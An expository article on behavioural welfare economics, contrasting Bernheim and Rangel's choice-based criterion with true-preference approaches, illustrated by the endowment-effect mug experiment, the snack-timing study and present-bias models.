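# Choice-based and true-preference welfare analysis in behavioural economics

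## Why inconsistent choices are a problem for measuring welfare

Welfare economists judge whether a policy, market or other arrangement leaves people better or worse off. They take most of their evidence from choices. If a person is free to have either of two things and picks one, they count her as better off with the one she picked. Behavioural economics, which applies findings from psychology to the study of economic decisions, has made this practice harder to defend, because people often choose differently from the same options when a seemingly irrelevant detail of the setting changes. In choice-based welfare analysis, economists still rely on choices but draw conclusions only where a person's choices agree. In true-preference analysis, they assume that a consistent preference lies behind the inconsistent choices and try to recover it. A third group of economists doubts that any such preference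 need exist, and would judge arrangements by the opportunities they give people.

### Revealed preference and the consistency it requires

Revealed preference is the practice of inferring what people prefer from what they choose. In the simplest version, if a person chooses *x* when she could have had *y*, an economist infers that *x* is at least as good as *y* for her. Enough of these inferences should produce a ranking of all the options, but only if her choices are consistent.

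The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest. Offered an apple, an orange or no dessert, she takes the apple. When the orange is gone and the apple is the last piece of fruit in the basket, she politely takes no dessert. Her first choice implies that she prefers the apple to no dessert and her second implies the reverse, so no single ranking of the three options can explain both.

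Erna breaks the condition that a person's choice should stay the same when options she did not choose are removed. In symbols, let *c(B)* be what she picks from a menu *B*. If a smaller menu *A*, formed by removing options from *B*, still contains *c(B)*, then *c(A)* = *c(B)*. Rubinstein and Salant (2008) explain in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* that a person who makes one pick from every possible menu behaves as if she were maximising some ranking exactly when her picks meet this condition. Where ties are possible, economists use a slightly more general version, the weak axiom of revealed preference: if she chooses *x* from a menu that includes *y*, she should not choose *y* and reject *x* from any other menu containing both.

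Consistency also lets us draw a general conclusion from a single choice. "She never takes *y* when *x* is available" is a much stronger claim than "she took *x* and left *y*", but for a consistent chooser the two are equivalent, so one observation is enough to support both. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) builds its proposal on this equivalence. It fails for Erna, who has taken the apple over nothing but sometimes takes nothing when there is an apple.

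Erna's choices are consistent if taking the last piece of fruit counts as a different act from taking one of two pieces, as it arguably does. Cases in which the menu stays the same and only the setting changes are harder. Bernheim and Rangel call a feature of the setting an *ancillary condition* if it may change what a person chooses but the analyst treats it as irrelevant to her welfare. Their examples include the time at which she decides, how the options are presented, the label "status quo" on one of them, and an arbitrary number she has just seen. Other authors use the terms "frames" or "contexts". *Context-dependent choice* means choosing differently from the same options when only an ancillary condition changes.

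### From choice to welfare

Even a perfectly consistent ranking is only a summary of behaviour. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone who, through a mental fault or a bad rule of thumb, always picks whatever makes him least happy. His choices pass every test of consistency, and the ranking an economist would infer from them is the exact reverse of what is good for him. Something has to connect choice with welfare, and Bernheim, writing in 2016, lists three premises that do this work in standard welfare economics:

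1. Each person is the best judge of her own well-being.
2. Coherent, stable preferences govern her judgements.
3. Those preferences guide her choices, since people choose with the aim of benefiting themselves.

Suppose a policy will lead Norma, Bernheim's example, to eat a salad instead of a sandwich. The three premises let the economist replace the question of whether she is better off, which looks like a matter of opinion, with the factual question of whether she would choose the salad over the sandwich. Without the third premise, the economist can no longer infer what she prefers from what she chooses. Without the first, the economist can infer what she prefers but not whether it is good for her. Without the second, the question of whether she would choose the salad may have no single answer, because she might choose it at noon and refuse it at six.

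Philosophers have long attacked the other two premises. For instance, people choose partly out of concern for others or loyalty to a tradition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia entry concludes that one cannot tie preference closely to both choice and a person's own welfare. Behavioural economics experiments bear most directly on the premise that preferences are stable.

### The coffee mug

In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) randomly assigned 77 students at Simon Fraser University to be sellers, choosers or buyers. Each seller was given a coffee mug and asked whether they would sell it at each of a series of prices from $0 to $9.25. Choosers started without a mug and said whether they would rather have a mug or the money at each of the same prices. Buyers said whether they would buy a mug at each price. The median valuation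 was $7.12 among sellers, $3.12 among choosers and $2.87 among buyers.

Sellers and choosers would both leave the room with either a mug or a sum of money, on identical terms, so a difference in wealth cannot explain why sellers asked more than twice as much. When the researchers repeated the design with 117 students at the University of British Columbia, leaving the price tags on the mugs, the medians were $7.00 for sellers, $3.50 for choosers and $2.00 for buyers.

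Confusion about the rules and habitual haggling do not explain the gap between what sellers ask and what buyers offer. Either should also have reduced students' trade in tokens that the experimenters had promised to redeem for a fixed sum. Yet over four experiments, trade in tokens reached 91 per cent of the predicted volume, against 31 per cent for mugs, pens and similar goods under the same trading rules. In another experiment a random draw set the price, so nobody could gain by overstating a valuation, but the median seller still asked $5.75 and the median buyer offered $2.25. The gap also did not close over four or five rounds of the same market. In a separate study by Knetsch that did not involve money, 89 per cent of students who started with a mug and could swap it for a chocolate bar ended with the mug. Only 10 per cent of those who started with the chocolate ended with the mug, and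 56 per cent of those who simply chose between the two took it.

The sellers and the choosers were different students, so nobody gave both valuations. Random assignment supports the inference that students like these would, on the whole, have answered differently in the other role, but it does not show that each of them would have. It is therefore a convenient simplification to speak of one person who values the mug at $3.12 as a chooser and $7.12 as a seller.

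Suppose a planner (an imagined official or adviser who acts for other people based on judgements about their welfare) must decide whether to give this person a mug or $5. She would take the money as a chooser but keep the mug as a seller. One could argue that the seller's figure is inflated by a brief feeling of loss, or that the chooser's is too low because she has not yet pictured the mug as hers. Either explanation may be right, but the figures alone don't establish either one. The buyers' $2.87 is close to the choosers' $3.12, but a two-to-one majority of settings doesn't settle the question, because the number on each side depends on which settings the experimenters included.

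Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler do not see this pattern as a mistake to correct, because they think people's preferences really do depend on what they already have. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, are less inclined to call the pattern reasonable, since being told that you own a mug is a poor reason to value it at twice what you would if told you could choose one. But they add that this does not settle which valuation is wrong, since the owners' $7.12 may be too high or the choosers' $3.12 too low.

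The answer affects how safety and environmental damage are valued, as well as mugs. Kahneman and his co-authors cite earlier work by Thaler in which people demanded ten to a hundred times as much to accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of sudden death as they would pay to remove the same risk. Guidance on valuing environmental damage had treated it as making little practical difference which of these two measures was used.

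### The snack a week ahead

The second experiment varies the time of day. For *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered 200 employees at workplaces in Amsterdam a free snack, to be delivered a week later. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were chocolate bars, crisps and coated nuts. Half the employees chose just after lunch and half in the late afternoon, when most would be hungry. Within each half, 50 would receive their snack after lunch and 50 in the late afternoon. The table gives the number in each group of 50 who chose an unhealthy snack.

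| | Chose after lunch | Chose in the late afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery after lunch | 13 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| Delivery in the late afternoon | 27 of 50 | 39 of 50 |

Reading down a column, more people wanted chocolate or crisps when they would be hungry at delivery. These choices are not inconsistent. Bernheim and Rangel would treat hunger at the time of eating as part of the option, because a chocolate bar eaten hungry is a different experience from one eaten after a full lunch. That reasoning does not explain the differences across a row, where the snack, day and hour of delivery are the same and only the person's probable hunger when asked changes. This change shifted choices by nine people in 50 in one row and twelve in the other, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (*p* < .004).

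Read and van Leeuwen came back at the promised hour and, without mentioning the earlier choice, told everyone to take whatever they liked. Depending on the group, 62 to 82 per cent of those who had asked for fruit now took something unhealthy. Hardly anyone switched the other way. Here the same people chose inconsistently, which the mug study could not show.

The researchers explain the switch with a formula that halves the value of any benefit that is not immediate. Suppose the fruit yields 25 units of benefit when eaten and 200 later, while the chocolate yields 100 when eaten and 100 later. At the moment of eating, the fruit is worth 25 + ½ × 200 = 125 and the chocolate 100 + ½ × 100 = 150, so the person chooses the chocolate. A week ahead, all the benefits lie in the future, so the fruit is worth ½ × 225 = 112.5 and the chocolate ½ × 200 = 100, and the person chooses the fruit. The formula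 predicts the reversal rather well, but a planner cannot use it to determine which set of weights measures the person's welfare.

Read and van Leeuwen begin by assuming that the preferences that should count are those a person will have when the consequences arrive, which would favour the chocolate. Bernheim and Rangel describe an argument for each side in such cases. One is that the choice made in advance is free of temptation, and the other is that only the choice made on the spot is made by someone who properly appreciates the reward. They see no way to decide between the two from choices alone. Infante and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the time-of-day effect, because the hour at which someone asks is no good reason to prefer either snack.

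Some odd choices are easier to interpret. Infante and colleagues contrast these experiments with energy markets in which rival suppliers sell an identical product at different tariffs and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. An analyst can call that choice a mistake with some confidence, because the options can be ranked objectively by price, regardless of how the customer sees them. There is no such ranking for apples and chocolate bars, or for a mug and $5.

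### Why choices should count at all

How to handle inconsistent choices depends on why economists deferred to choices in the first place, and Bernheim and Rangel find two possible reasons in the standard method. One is that a person has objectives, which her choices reveal and the analyst respects. The other is that her choices carry authority simply because they are hers, so that calling *x* better for her than *y* just means that she chooses *x* over *y*. When people choose consistently, both views lead to the same welfare judgements, and economists don't have to pick between them. They do have to pick when a person's choices imply two different valuations of the mug. An economist who cares about her objectives must find out which valuation comes closer to them, and will need psychology or some other evidence to do so. If the economist defers to choice as such, the two choices have equal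 standing and no further fact can settle which to follow.

Bernheim and Rangel base welfare on choice itself. They argue that a utility function fitted to someone's behaviour only restates that behaviour, so it cannot settle which of two conflicting choices should count. Rubinstein and Salant disagree, arguing that when economists talk about welfare they mean something mental. In their example, two players each pick *a* or *b*. Both players like it best when both pick *a*, second best when both pick *b*, and least when their picks differ. Economists readily say that both picking *a* is better for everyone, yet neither player ever chooses between the two matched outcomes, because neither controls the other's move. A defender of choice could answer that someone might offer a player that choice directly, outside the game. That seems a fair reply, but it relies on choices people would make rather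 than choices they do make.

Bernheim's later paper complicates the division by rejecting outright the premise of stable preferences. At a given moment he may be worried about money, pleased with his work and irritated by a mosquito bite, but he thinks these feelings have no overall sum in his mind until he has to make a decision, and the weights he then gives them may vary with the setting. He still defers to well-informed choices because, he argues, a person choosing for herself and an adviser choosing for her are both trying to select what benefits her.

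Bernheim and Rangel would conclude that the mug is worth between $3.12 and $7.12 to the person who values it at the lower sum as a chooser and the higher as a seller. They would not try to narrow that range. Economists who practise preference purification, the reconstruction of what she would have preferred without errors of reasoning, would look for the one valuation that underlies both answers. Sugden doubts that she has an "inner rational agent" with a settled price for mugs, and would ask instead whether she has the opportunity to keep, sell or buy one on terms she is willing to accept.

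## Bernheim and Rangel's criterion: respect what choices agree on

The person in the mug example gives conflicting answers about $5, but not about every sum. Whether choosing or selling, she would take the mug over $2, and $10 over the mug. Bernheim and Rangel build their welfare criterion from the comparisons on which a person's choices agree, and leave the rest undecided. To apply it, an economist needs to know only what the person would choose in each setting, whether she decides by consulting her preferences, by following a rule of thumb or by some process that nobody understands.

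### Situations, choices and the welfare-relevant domain

Standard theory describes a decision by its menu, the set of options open to the person. Bernheim and Rangel define a *generalized choice situation* as a pair (*A*, *d*), where *A* is the menu and *d* is an ancillary condition under which the person chooses from it. The mug experiment contains two situations with the same menu, ({mug, $5}, chooser) and ({mug, $5}, seller). An option can be as complex as a lottery or a lifetime of consumption. The analyst has to decide which features belong to the option and which to the ancillary condition. The method works with any such division, but the results depend on the one chosen.

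The *choice correspondence*, *C*, is the record of behaviour. *C*(*A*, *d*) is the set of options she is willing to choose from menu *A* under condition *d*. The set usually contains one option, but it contains several when she would be happy with any of them.

The situations an economist considers depend on the theory of behaviour in use. Textbook consumer theory has no ancillary conditions, while a theory of procrastination needs many, because the timing of decisions matters. The economist then selects the *welfare-relevant domain*, the subset of these situations used to judge the person's welfare. There may be grounds for excluding a situation, for example if the person misread the menu, but Bernheim and Rangel treat that as a separate task. Their formal results take the domain as given and allow it to contain conflicting choices.

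Bernheim and Rangel assume that every finite menu appears in the domain under at least one ancillary condition, and that the person is willing to choose something in every situation. Nobody has ever faced every finite menu, so the economist must predict most of the choice correspondence *C*. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, accept this and allow economists to fill the gaps with the usual statistical methods. The welfare judgements can then be no more reliable than those predictions.

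### Comparing two options

One choice of *x* over *y* does not show that an inconsistent chooser never takes *y* when *x* is available, so Bernheim and Rangel look at all her choices. They define two relations, each of which covers every welfare-relevant situation in which both options are available:

- *x* R′ *y* holds when she is never willing to choose *y* unless she is also willing to choose *x*.
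- *x* P* *y* holds when she is never willing to choose *y*.

R′ generalises "at least as good as", and P*, the *unambiguous choice relation*, generalises "better than". P* ranks *x* above *y* if a person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. She need not choose *x* every time, since she may like some third option more than either. If she chooses *x* in one situation and *y* in another, with both available each time, P* does not rank them.

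Suppose the domain contains both roles for the imaginary person who values the mug at $3.12 as a chooser and $7.12 as a seller. She picks the mug over any sum below $3.12 in both roles, so the mug is unambiguously better than $3. She picks any sum above $7.12 over the mug in both roles, so $8 is unambiguously better than the mug. For sums between those figures, she picks the money as a chooser and the mug as a seller. The mug is therefore worth between $3.12 and $7.12 to her, and the criterion gives no basis for narrowing that range or for favouring its midpoint, $5.12.

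The two medians come from different students, so the range does not describe any one participant. Individual students' ranges might be much narrower or much wider. The same calculation with the second university's medians gives $3.50 to $7.00.

### Why the comparisons cannot run in a circle

A planner choosing from a menu needs at least one option that no other option beats. If *a* is better than *b*, *b* better than *c* and *c* better than *a*, a menu of these three has no such option, and a planner who kept switching to a better one would never stop. Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* never produces such a cycle, however erratic the choices.

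To prove this, suppose there were a circle, and consider the menu of all its members. By assumption, the domain contains that menu under some condition, and she is willing to choose something from it. But every option on that menu has another option on the menu above it, so by the definition of P* she is unwilling to choose any of them, which contradicts the assumption.

Bernheim and Rangel illustrate the point with a person who faces no ancillary conditions but is inconsistent all the same:

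| Menu | Her choice |
|---|---|
| *a*, *b* | *a* |
| *b*, *c* | *b* |
| *a*, *c* | *c* |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | *a* |

Her choices from the three pairs form a cycle, but P* does not, because it also takes account of her choice from the full menu. She never chooses *b* when *a* is available, so *a* P* *b*, and she never chooses *c* when *b* is available, so *b* P* *c*. But she chooses *c* from the pair of *a* and *c*, and *a* from all three, so P* does not rank *a* against *c*. A planner choosing for her from the full menu can choose *a*, since P* ranks neither *b* nor *c* above it.

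If we leave the three-option menu out of the domain, she never takes *a* from the remaining menus when *c* is available, so *c* P* *a*, which completes the circle. Each of the three options now has a better one, so the planner has nothing to recommend. The remedy is to find out what she would choose from all three, by asking her or by using a reliable model. Some analysts may want to trust only choices between pairs because they think simple decisions are the clearest, but they would lose the guarantee against circles.

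The example also shows a drawback of P*. Ordinary preferences are transitive, so if *a* beats *b* and *b* beats *c*, then *a* beats *c*. P* need not be transitive, but it has the weaker property that a chain of improvements never leads to something worse than the starting point by the same standard.

R′ can form a cycle when there are ties. Suppose she makes the same choices from the pairs but is happy with any of the three from the full menu. Then *a* R′ *b*, *b* R′ *c* and *c* R′ *a* all hold, and none holds in reverse. Bernheim and Rangel prove that a cycle of R′ comparisons is impossible if any of them is also a P* comparison. A planner can therefore use R′ for "no worse than" and P* for "better than" without approving a series of improvements that ends where it began.

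### The strongest ranking that never overrules a choice

Bernheim and Rangel call an option a *weak individual welfare optimum* on a menu if nothing else on the menu beats it under P*. Anything a person is willing to choose from the menu in a welfare-relevant situation qualifies, because if she chooses *y* when *x* is available, then *x* P* *y* is false. By this standard, no tax, ban or advice can improve on her choice. An analyst who wants to justify interfering for her own good must first show that the choice does not belong in the welfare-relevant domain.

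An option can also be an optimum on a menu from which she never chooses it. Bernheim and Rangel imagine a shopper who picks strawberry jam whenever the shop offers only one other flavour, and buys nothing when it offers thirty. Buying nothing may be best for him, since he chooses that from the large display, but strawberry may be best, since he chooses it over each rival, and over nothing, when the decision is easier. His choices don't settle which is best, so both are optima under P*.

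Many other relations also never contradict a choice, including the empty relation, which ranks nothing above anything. Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* makes every comparison that any such relation makes. Suppose another relation ranks *x* above *y* and P* does not. Then in some welfare-relevant situation the chooser picks *y* while *x* is available, so the other relation contradicts her choice. An economist who wants to make a comparison that P* does not make must therefore either contradict one of her choices or remove it from the welfare-relevant domain.

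In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim (2016) derives P* a different way, from three requirements that he thinks any sensible criterion should meet. First, the criterion should contain no cycles. Second, if a person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, *x* should count as better than *y*. Third, if she chooses *x* in a welfare-relevant situation, nothing else on that menu should count as better than *x*. P* is the only relation that meets all three, because the second requirement implies every comparison that P* makes and the third rules out all others.

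Most of the dispute is over the rule that nothing may count as better than what a person chose. Bernheim defends it by pointing out that the analyst has already had the opportunity to remove from the domain any choice there is good reason to call a mistake. The argument is fair, but it doesn't deal with mistakes that nobody can identify. If people do have settled preferences and some of their errors are hard to detect, a criterion that never overrules their choices will respect those errors too, and believers in true preferences argue that P* can then rank a worse option above a better one. The theorem shows that P* ranks as many pairs of options as a criterion can while deferring to every choice in the domain, but it cannot show that this deference is right.

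### Ranges in place of prices

Economists usually measure the value of a change in money by the *compensating variation*, the payment that would leave a person exactly as well off as before. When her choices conflict, there may be no single such payment. Bernheim and Rangel replace it with two figures, *CV-A* and *CV-B*. She unambiguously chooses her new position, payment included, over her old one if the payment is above CV-A, and the old position over the new one if it is below CV-B. CV-A is never smaller than CV-B, and for payments between them, she doesn't unambiguously choose either position.

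Suppose that a woman buys six cups of coffee a week at $4 each, and four when the price rises to $6. She spends $24 either way, so she loses two cups a week. If her demand curve is a straight line, those cups are worth $10 to her, and $10 a week is the standard compensating variation. Now suppose that the value she puts on coffee can vary from half to one and a half times the usual amount, depending on an arbitrary number she has recently seen, although her choices are consistent for any given number. Psychologists call this pattern coherent arbitrariness. Bernheim and Rangel's formula, which assumes that her income does not affect how much coffee she wants, values the two lost cups at both ends of this range, giving a CV-B of $5 and a CV-A of $15. A payment of $16 certainly makes up for the price rise and one of $4 certainly does not, but whether $12 is enough depends on the number she saw.

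Bernheim's own example has the same form as the mug. A man holds two football tickets, and depending on the setting, the least he would accept for them is between $50 and $60. Having and using the tickets is therefore worth $50 to $60 to him. In general, a policy is worth adopting if it costs less than the lowest value in the range of its benefits, and not if it costs more than the highest. A planner should give our imaginary mug owner a mug if it costs $2, but not if it costs $9. If it costs $5, the criterion gives no answer.

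Under this method, a policy that changes only how people choose, such as re-ordering a list or relabelling one option as the default, always has an ambiguous value by itself, even if it alters nearly everyone's decisions. Suppose that the menu stays the same while the ancillary condition changes, and that a person picks *x* before and *y* after. She chose each with the other available, so neither is unambiguously better. Without any payment, the change is therefore neither an improvement nor a harm, and the range from CV-B to CV-A must include zero. Anyone who wants to call the change a benefit has to argue that the choices people made under the old arrangement, or some others in the domain, should not count.

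These measures also differ from the ordinary ones in that the compensation for a series of changes may not equal the sum of the compensations for each change. Bernheim and Rangel don't consider this a serious defect, because an analyst can value the whole series at once.

### Agreement among selves, efficient markets and small anomalies

Under two assumptions, P* is equivalent to a unanimous vote among different versions of the coffee drinker, one for each number she could have seen. Every menu must be able to occur with every ancillary condition, and under each ancillary condition she must choose as if she were maximising a consistent ranking. Then *x* is unambiguously better than *y* exactly when all the rankings place *x* above *y*. This is the Pareto criterion, which economists normally apply to different people, applied to one person's "multiple selves".

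One can use the result without believing that the selves exist. Bernheim (2008) insists in an earlier lecture, *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, that the method does not combine preferences of any kind. Two psychologists might explain a person's behaviour by different sets of inner preferences. If their theories imply the same choices, they also imply the same P*, whereas a procedure that combined the inner preferences might give a different result for each theory.

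Bernheim and Rangel also extend P* to groups of people. They call an allocation of goods weakly efficient if no feasible alternative is unambiguously better for everyone. They prove that competitive markets lead to such allocations even if consumers' choices are highly inconsistent, so long as firms maximise profit, the usual market failures are absent and every consumer choice is in the domain. The result is very general, partly because P* may leave many alternatives unranked. A single consumer whose choices conflict about everything would make every allocation weakly efficient, because no alternative could be unambiguously better for that consumer.

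Bernheim and Rangel prove that as a person's choices come closer to those of a consistent maximiser, CV-A and CV-B both converge on the standard compensating variation, and the welfare optima converge on the option that maximises utility. For example, if stray numbers could move the value of the woman's coffee by only 5 per cent either way, her compensation would lie between $9.50 and $10.50. This result justifies economists' long-standing assumption that they may ignore small inconsistencies. It also allows those who disagree about the size of the anomalies to adopt the method before they settle the question. The result helps little with the mug, because the seller's figure is more than twice the chooser's.

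### Present bias

The formula that predicts the switch from fruit to chocolate, by halving any benefit that is not immediate, belongs to a model called *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, which the economists David Laibson, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin popularised in the late 1990s. At time *t* a person maximises

*u*(*c*ₜ) + β[δ*u*(*c*ₜ₊₁) + δ²*u*(*c*ₜ₊₂) + …],

where *u*(*c*ₜ) is the benefit she gets from what she consumes at *t*. The factor δ is an ordinary discount for each period of delay. The factor β, which is below 1, is an extra discount on everything that is not happening now. To keep the arithmetic simple, let β be 0.5 and δ be 1, and let *u*(*c*) equal *c*.

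She can have 10 in period 2 or 15 in period 3. If she has to commit in period 1, both rewards lie in the future, so she values them at 5 and 7.5 and chooses the 15. If she decides in period 2, the 10 is immediate and worth 10 to her, while the 15 is still worth 7.5, so she takes the 10.

Economists often judge such cases by the *long-run criterion*, which ignores β and discounts only by δ. By that criterion, she should wait because 15 is more than 10, and her choice in period 2 is a lapse of self-control. If the domain includes both choices, P* ranks neither reward above the other.

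Bernheim and Rangel work out exactly when P* does rank two plans in this model, assuming that she correctly foresees her own later choices and that the domain includes every way of arranging the decision. Let *U* be the value she puts on a plan in period 1, and let *W* be its value when β applies again for every further period of delay:

*U* = *c*₁ + ½*c*₂ + ½*c*₃ + ½*c*₄ + …

*W* = *c*₁ + ½*c*₂ + ¼*c*₃ + ⅛*c*₄ + …

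One plan is unambiguously better than another exactly when its *W* exceeds the other's *U*. Waiting for 15 has a *W* of 3.75 and a *U* of 7.5, while taking 10 in period 2 has a *W* and a *U* of 5. Neither plan's *W* exceeds the other's *U*, so the criterion does not rank them. For waiting to be unambiguously better, a quarter of the later reward must exceed 5, so the reward must be more than 20, which is twice the earlier one. This is consistent with her choices, because she would wait for a reward above 20 even in period 2.

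The threshold goes up if both rewards come one period later. A reward in period 4 is unambiguously better than 10 in period 3 only if it is more than 40, although anything above 20 would be enough if she faced a simple choice between them at any one date. The difference comes from decisions that she makes in stages. An awkward consequence is that 15 in period 3 is not unambiguously better than 10 in the same period, because the 15 has a *W* of 3.75 and the 10 has a *U* of 5.

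The following decision produces this result. In period 1 she can lock in the 10 or keep the 15 open. If she keeps it open, she can swap it in period 2 for an immediate 8, and she will, because she will then value the later 15 at only 7.5. She foresees this in period 1, when 8 in period 2 is worth 4 to her and the guaranteed 10 is worth 5. She therefore locks in the 10, even though the 15 was available.

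In the 2008 lecture, Bernheim calls it surprising that more consumption in every period need not be unambiguously better. He says that anyone uncomfortable with this has already judged staged decisions of this kind to be a poor guide to the consumer's welfare, and should make that judgement explicit by changing the domain. Most people would surely agree with that judgement. Nobody doubts that 15 is better for her than 10 on the same day, and a domain that leaves the question open is too inclusive to be of much use here.

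The problem grows as payments move further into the future. If each period is a day and β is 0.95, a payment due on day 30 must be more than four times as large as another due on the same day to count as unambiguously better. Bernheim and Rangel concede that, with figures like these, their criterion may be informative about putting off a chore but not about saving for retirement.

The long-run criterion gives an answer at any horizon, but only by overriding her choice in period 2. Bernheim objects that nothing in the model justifies this, because the same formula fits a person who is truly happiest when living in the moment and who over-intellectualises decisions about the future. He notes that people are said to regret on their deathbeds having worked too much, and wonders whether economists who favour the long-run criterion are successful workaholics who think everyone should be like them.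 He does accept that addiction is harmful, because of neurobiological evidence about how addictive substances affect decisions, but that evidence does not extend to everyone who takes 10 today over 15 tomorrow.

Another common approach treats the person at each date as a separate self and looks for plans that the selves would not unanimously agree to change. The theorem about multiple selves does not support this approach here, because nobody can choose what they consumed last year, so not every menu can occur at every date. Economists usually address this by assuming that each self does not care about the past. Consuming everything in the final period then always counts as an optimum, even when β is 1 and the person has no present bias, because the last self would object to any other plan. P* does better in this case, because *W* and *U* become equal as β approaches 1, which restores the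 ordinary ranking.

### Whether the criterion leaves too much undecided

Bernheim and Rangel advise economists to follow choice where it gives clear guidance and "to live with whatever ambiguity remains". Sugden, in *The Community of Advantage*, called this advice rather unhelpful, though he later regretted the remark. Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) answers Sugden's criticisms of the approach as a whole. The defence against the charge that P* settles too little is that an economist who doesn't know which of two conflicting choices to trust should admit it, which Bernheim considers a matter of intellectual honesty. If the range is too wide for the purpose, the analyst should look for evidence that some of the choices were mistaken.

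A range can still be enough to rank many options. Bernheim and Taubinsky describe a woman who plans to have salad for lunch but wants pizza when lunchtime comes. P* cannot rank the two meals, but it might well rank salad and 50 cents above pizza, and pizza and 75 cents above salad. If these invented figures were right, her inconsistency would matter only for policies with very small stakes. Bernheim and Taubinsky accept that the criterion "may not be very discerning" where conflicts are pervasive, and that whether this matters will depend on the policy.

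The most extreme situations in the domain set the two ends of a range, and this seems a more serious weakness than width alone. A single peculiar setting can widen the range, and adding ordinary ones cannot narrow it. Adding situations to the domain can remove P* comparisons but never create them. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that if the domain included every conceivable situation, choice might be "essentially useless as a normative guide".

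One could instead estimate how likely each choice is to be a mistake and calculate an average, which would give the football tickets a single value between $50 and $60. Bernheim and Taubinsky reject this approach because it assumes that the man has one true valuation, which he may not, and because nobody has an objective method for finding the probabilities. An analyst cannot safely assume that outlying choices are the mistakes, because if confusing settings are more common than clear ones, the outliers may be the best available evidence of what people really want.

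These are good reasons not to take an average, but they don't help a planner who has to give someone either a mug or $5, because P* ranks neither above the other. The planner will have to base the decision on something other than this person's welfare, such as cost, unless there are grounds for discounting what the person chose in one of the two roles.

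## Which choices the analyst may set aside

P* does rank the mug against $5 for our imaginary student if a planner drops one of her two roles from the welfare-relevant domain. If the planner keeps only her answers as a chooser, the mug is worth $3.12 to her and she is better off with the money, but she is better off with the mug if the planner keeps only her answers as a seller, which value it at $7.12.

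Dropping situations never removes a comparison from P*, because if a person never takes *y* when *x* is available anywhere in the domain, she never does so in any part of it. Economists can therefore make P* as decisive as they like by dropping enough situations, so they need a good reason for each one they drop. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that much of what behavioural economists write about "true preferences" is informal argument about which of two conflicting choices to ignore. They would like economists to argue this openly, and they consider several possible grounds for ignoring a choice.

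### Choices made on a misunderstanding

Bernheim and Rangel's most developed reason for setting aside a choice is that the person was wrong about her options. If she mistakes one menu for another, her choice is poor evidence about the real one. She might attend to only a few of the options, forget a relevant fact, forecast the consequences badly or learn too slowly from experience. In principle, an economist could work out which menu she had in mind and treat her choice as a choice from that menu. Bernheim and Rangel suspect that this is usually beyond present-day psychology and neuroscience, so they exclude the choice.

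In their example, a man picks *x* over *y* when someone describes both options aloud, and *y* over *x* when part of the description is in writing. The two choices alone don't show which one the analyst should follow. If we then learn that the room was dark, most people would go by his choice of *x*. They would do the same if an eye doctor certified that he was blind or a brain scan revealed damage to the circuits that process vision. These facts bear only on whether he could take in the information, not on what he wants.

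Analysts often lack hard evidence for setting a choice aside. American visitors to Britain suffer many injuries and deaths because they look left before stepping into the road, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. Bernheim and Rangel call such a situation provisionally suspect and look instead at how the same people cross when they are visibly watching the traffic. Anyone who disagrees can put the situation back into the set of choices used to judge welfare and see which judgements change.

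Bernheim and Rangel's most ambitious case is addiction. One system in the brain learns how strongly particular cues predict later rewards. Repeated use of an addictive drug makes this system malfunction, so that it overestimates the coming reward whenever cues linked to the drug are present. Because the addict then chooses on a faulty forecast, Bernheim and Rangel would judge his welfare by what he chooses in other conditions, such as when he commits himself in advance. A critic could object that the cue changes what he wants as well as what he expects. They answer that the forecast is faulty whether or not the same system plays a part in enjoyment. That seems a sufficient reason to distrust the choice, though it leaves open how much a correctly informed addict would still want the drug.

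Nearly every choice is suspect for some people, such as young children and those with advanced dementia or severe brain injury. Bernheim and Rangel accept paternalism here, and propose replacing these choices with those of similar people whose decision-making works. The replacement choices have to fit the person's feelings as well as their circumstances. Someone having a paralysing anxiety attack may be unable to decide anything, but a calm person's choices would be a bad substitute because a calm person isn't suffering. The economist would have to predict what someone with sound judgement would choose while feeling that bad.

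The test gives the analyst little reason to set aside any of the choices about the mug. The students could see the mug and the sums of money in either role, and the trade in tokens makes confusion about the rules an unlikely explanation. Choosers might fail to foresee how attached they would become to a mug of their own, but the analyst would need evidence of this forecasting error, perhaps from asking choosers to predict their own selling prices.

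### Coherent, simple and frequent choices

Economists might instead set aside the few choices that don't fit when most of someone's behaviour is orderly, a test known as the *coherence* criterion. But every choice is coherent taken alone, so economists can make any behaviour look orderly by considering few enough choices at a time. Bernheim and Rangel admit that they have no general way to tell how many choices are enough.

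They do find a use for coherence in the model of present bias. When the domain included every way of arranging the decision, 15 in period 3 was not unambiguously better than 10 in period 3, because some decisions were made in stages. A person arguably decides from one point of view when she settles a whole plan at a single moment, but not when she decides in stages. If we drop the staged decisions, 15 in period 3 becomes unambiguously better than 10 in period 3, since at every date she would take 15 over 10 in the same period. The conflict between 10 in period 2 and 15 in period 3 remains, because she makes each of those choices in a single step.

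Yet Bernheim and Rangel prove that if she has an ordinary budget, which she can shift smoothly between periods, the only plan that now counts as best is the one she would choose in period 1. To see why, suppose that the plan of waiting for 15 also gives her a penny more in period 1. By period 2 she either has had that penny or has not, so nobody can then offer her both plans, and only her choice in period 1 compares them. In period 1 waiting is worth 7.51 to her and the 10 is worth 5, so P* ranks waiting above taking the 10. If the first period is short, the result comes close to the long-run criterion. This is rather weak support for that criterion, because the earliest point of view prevails only because nobody can test how she would later trade off consumption that is already in the past.

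An analyst using a *simplicity* criterion would count only one-off choices between two options. These choices can form a cycle, as those between *a*, *b* and *c* did. In the present-bias model, the criterion gives the same result as dropping staged decisions. It does not help with the mug example, because the students in both roles were already answering a series of simple questions about a mug and a sum of money.

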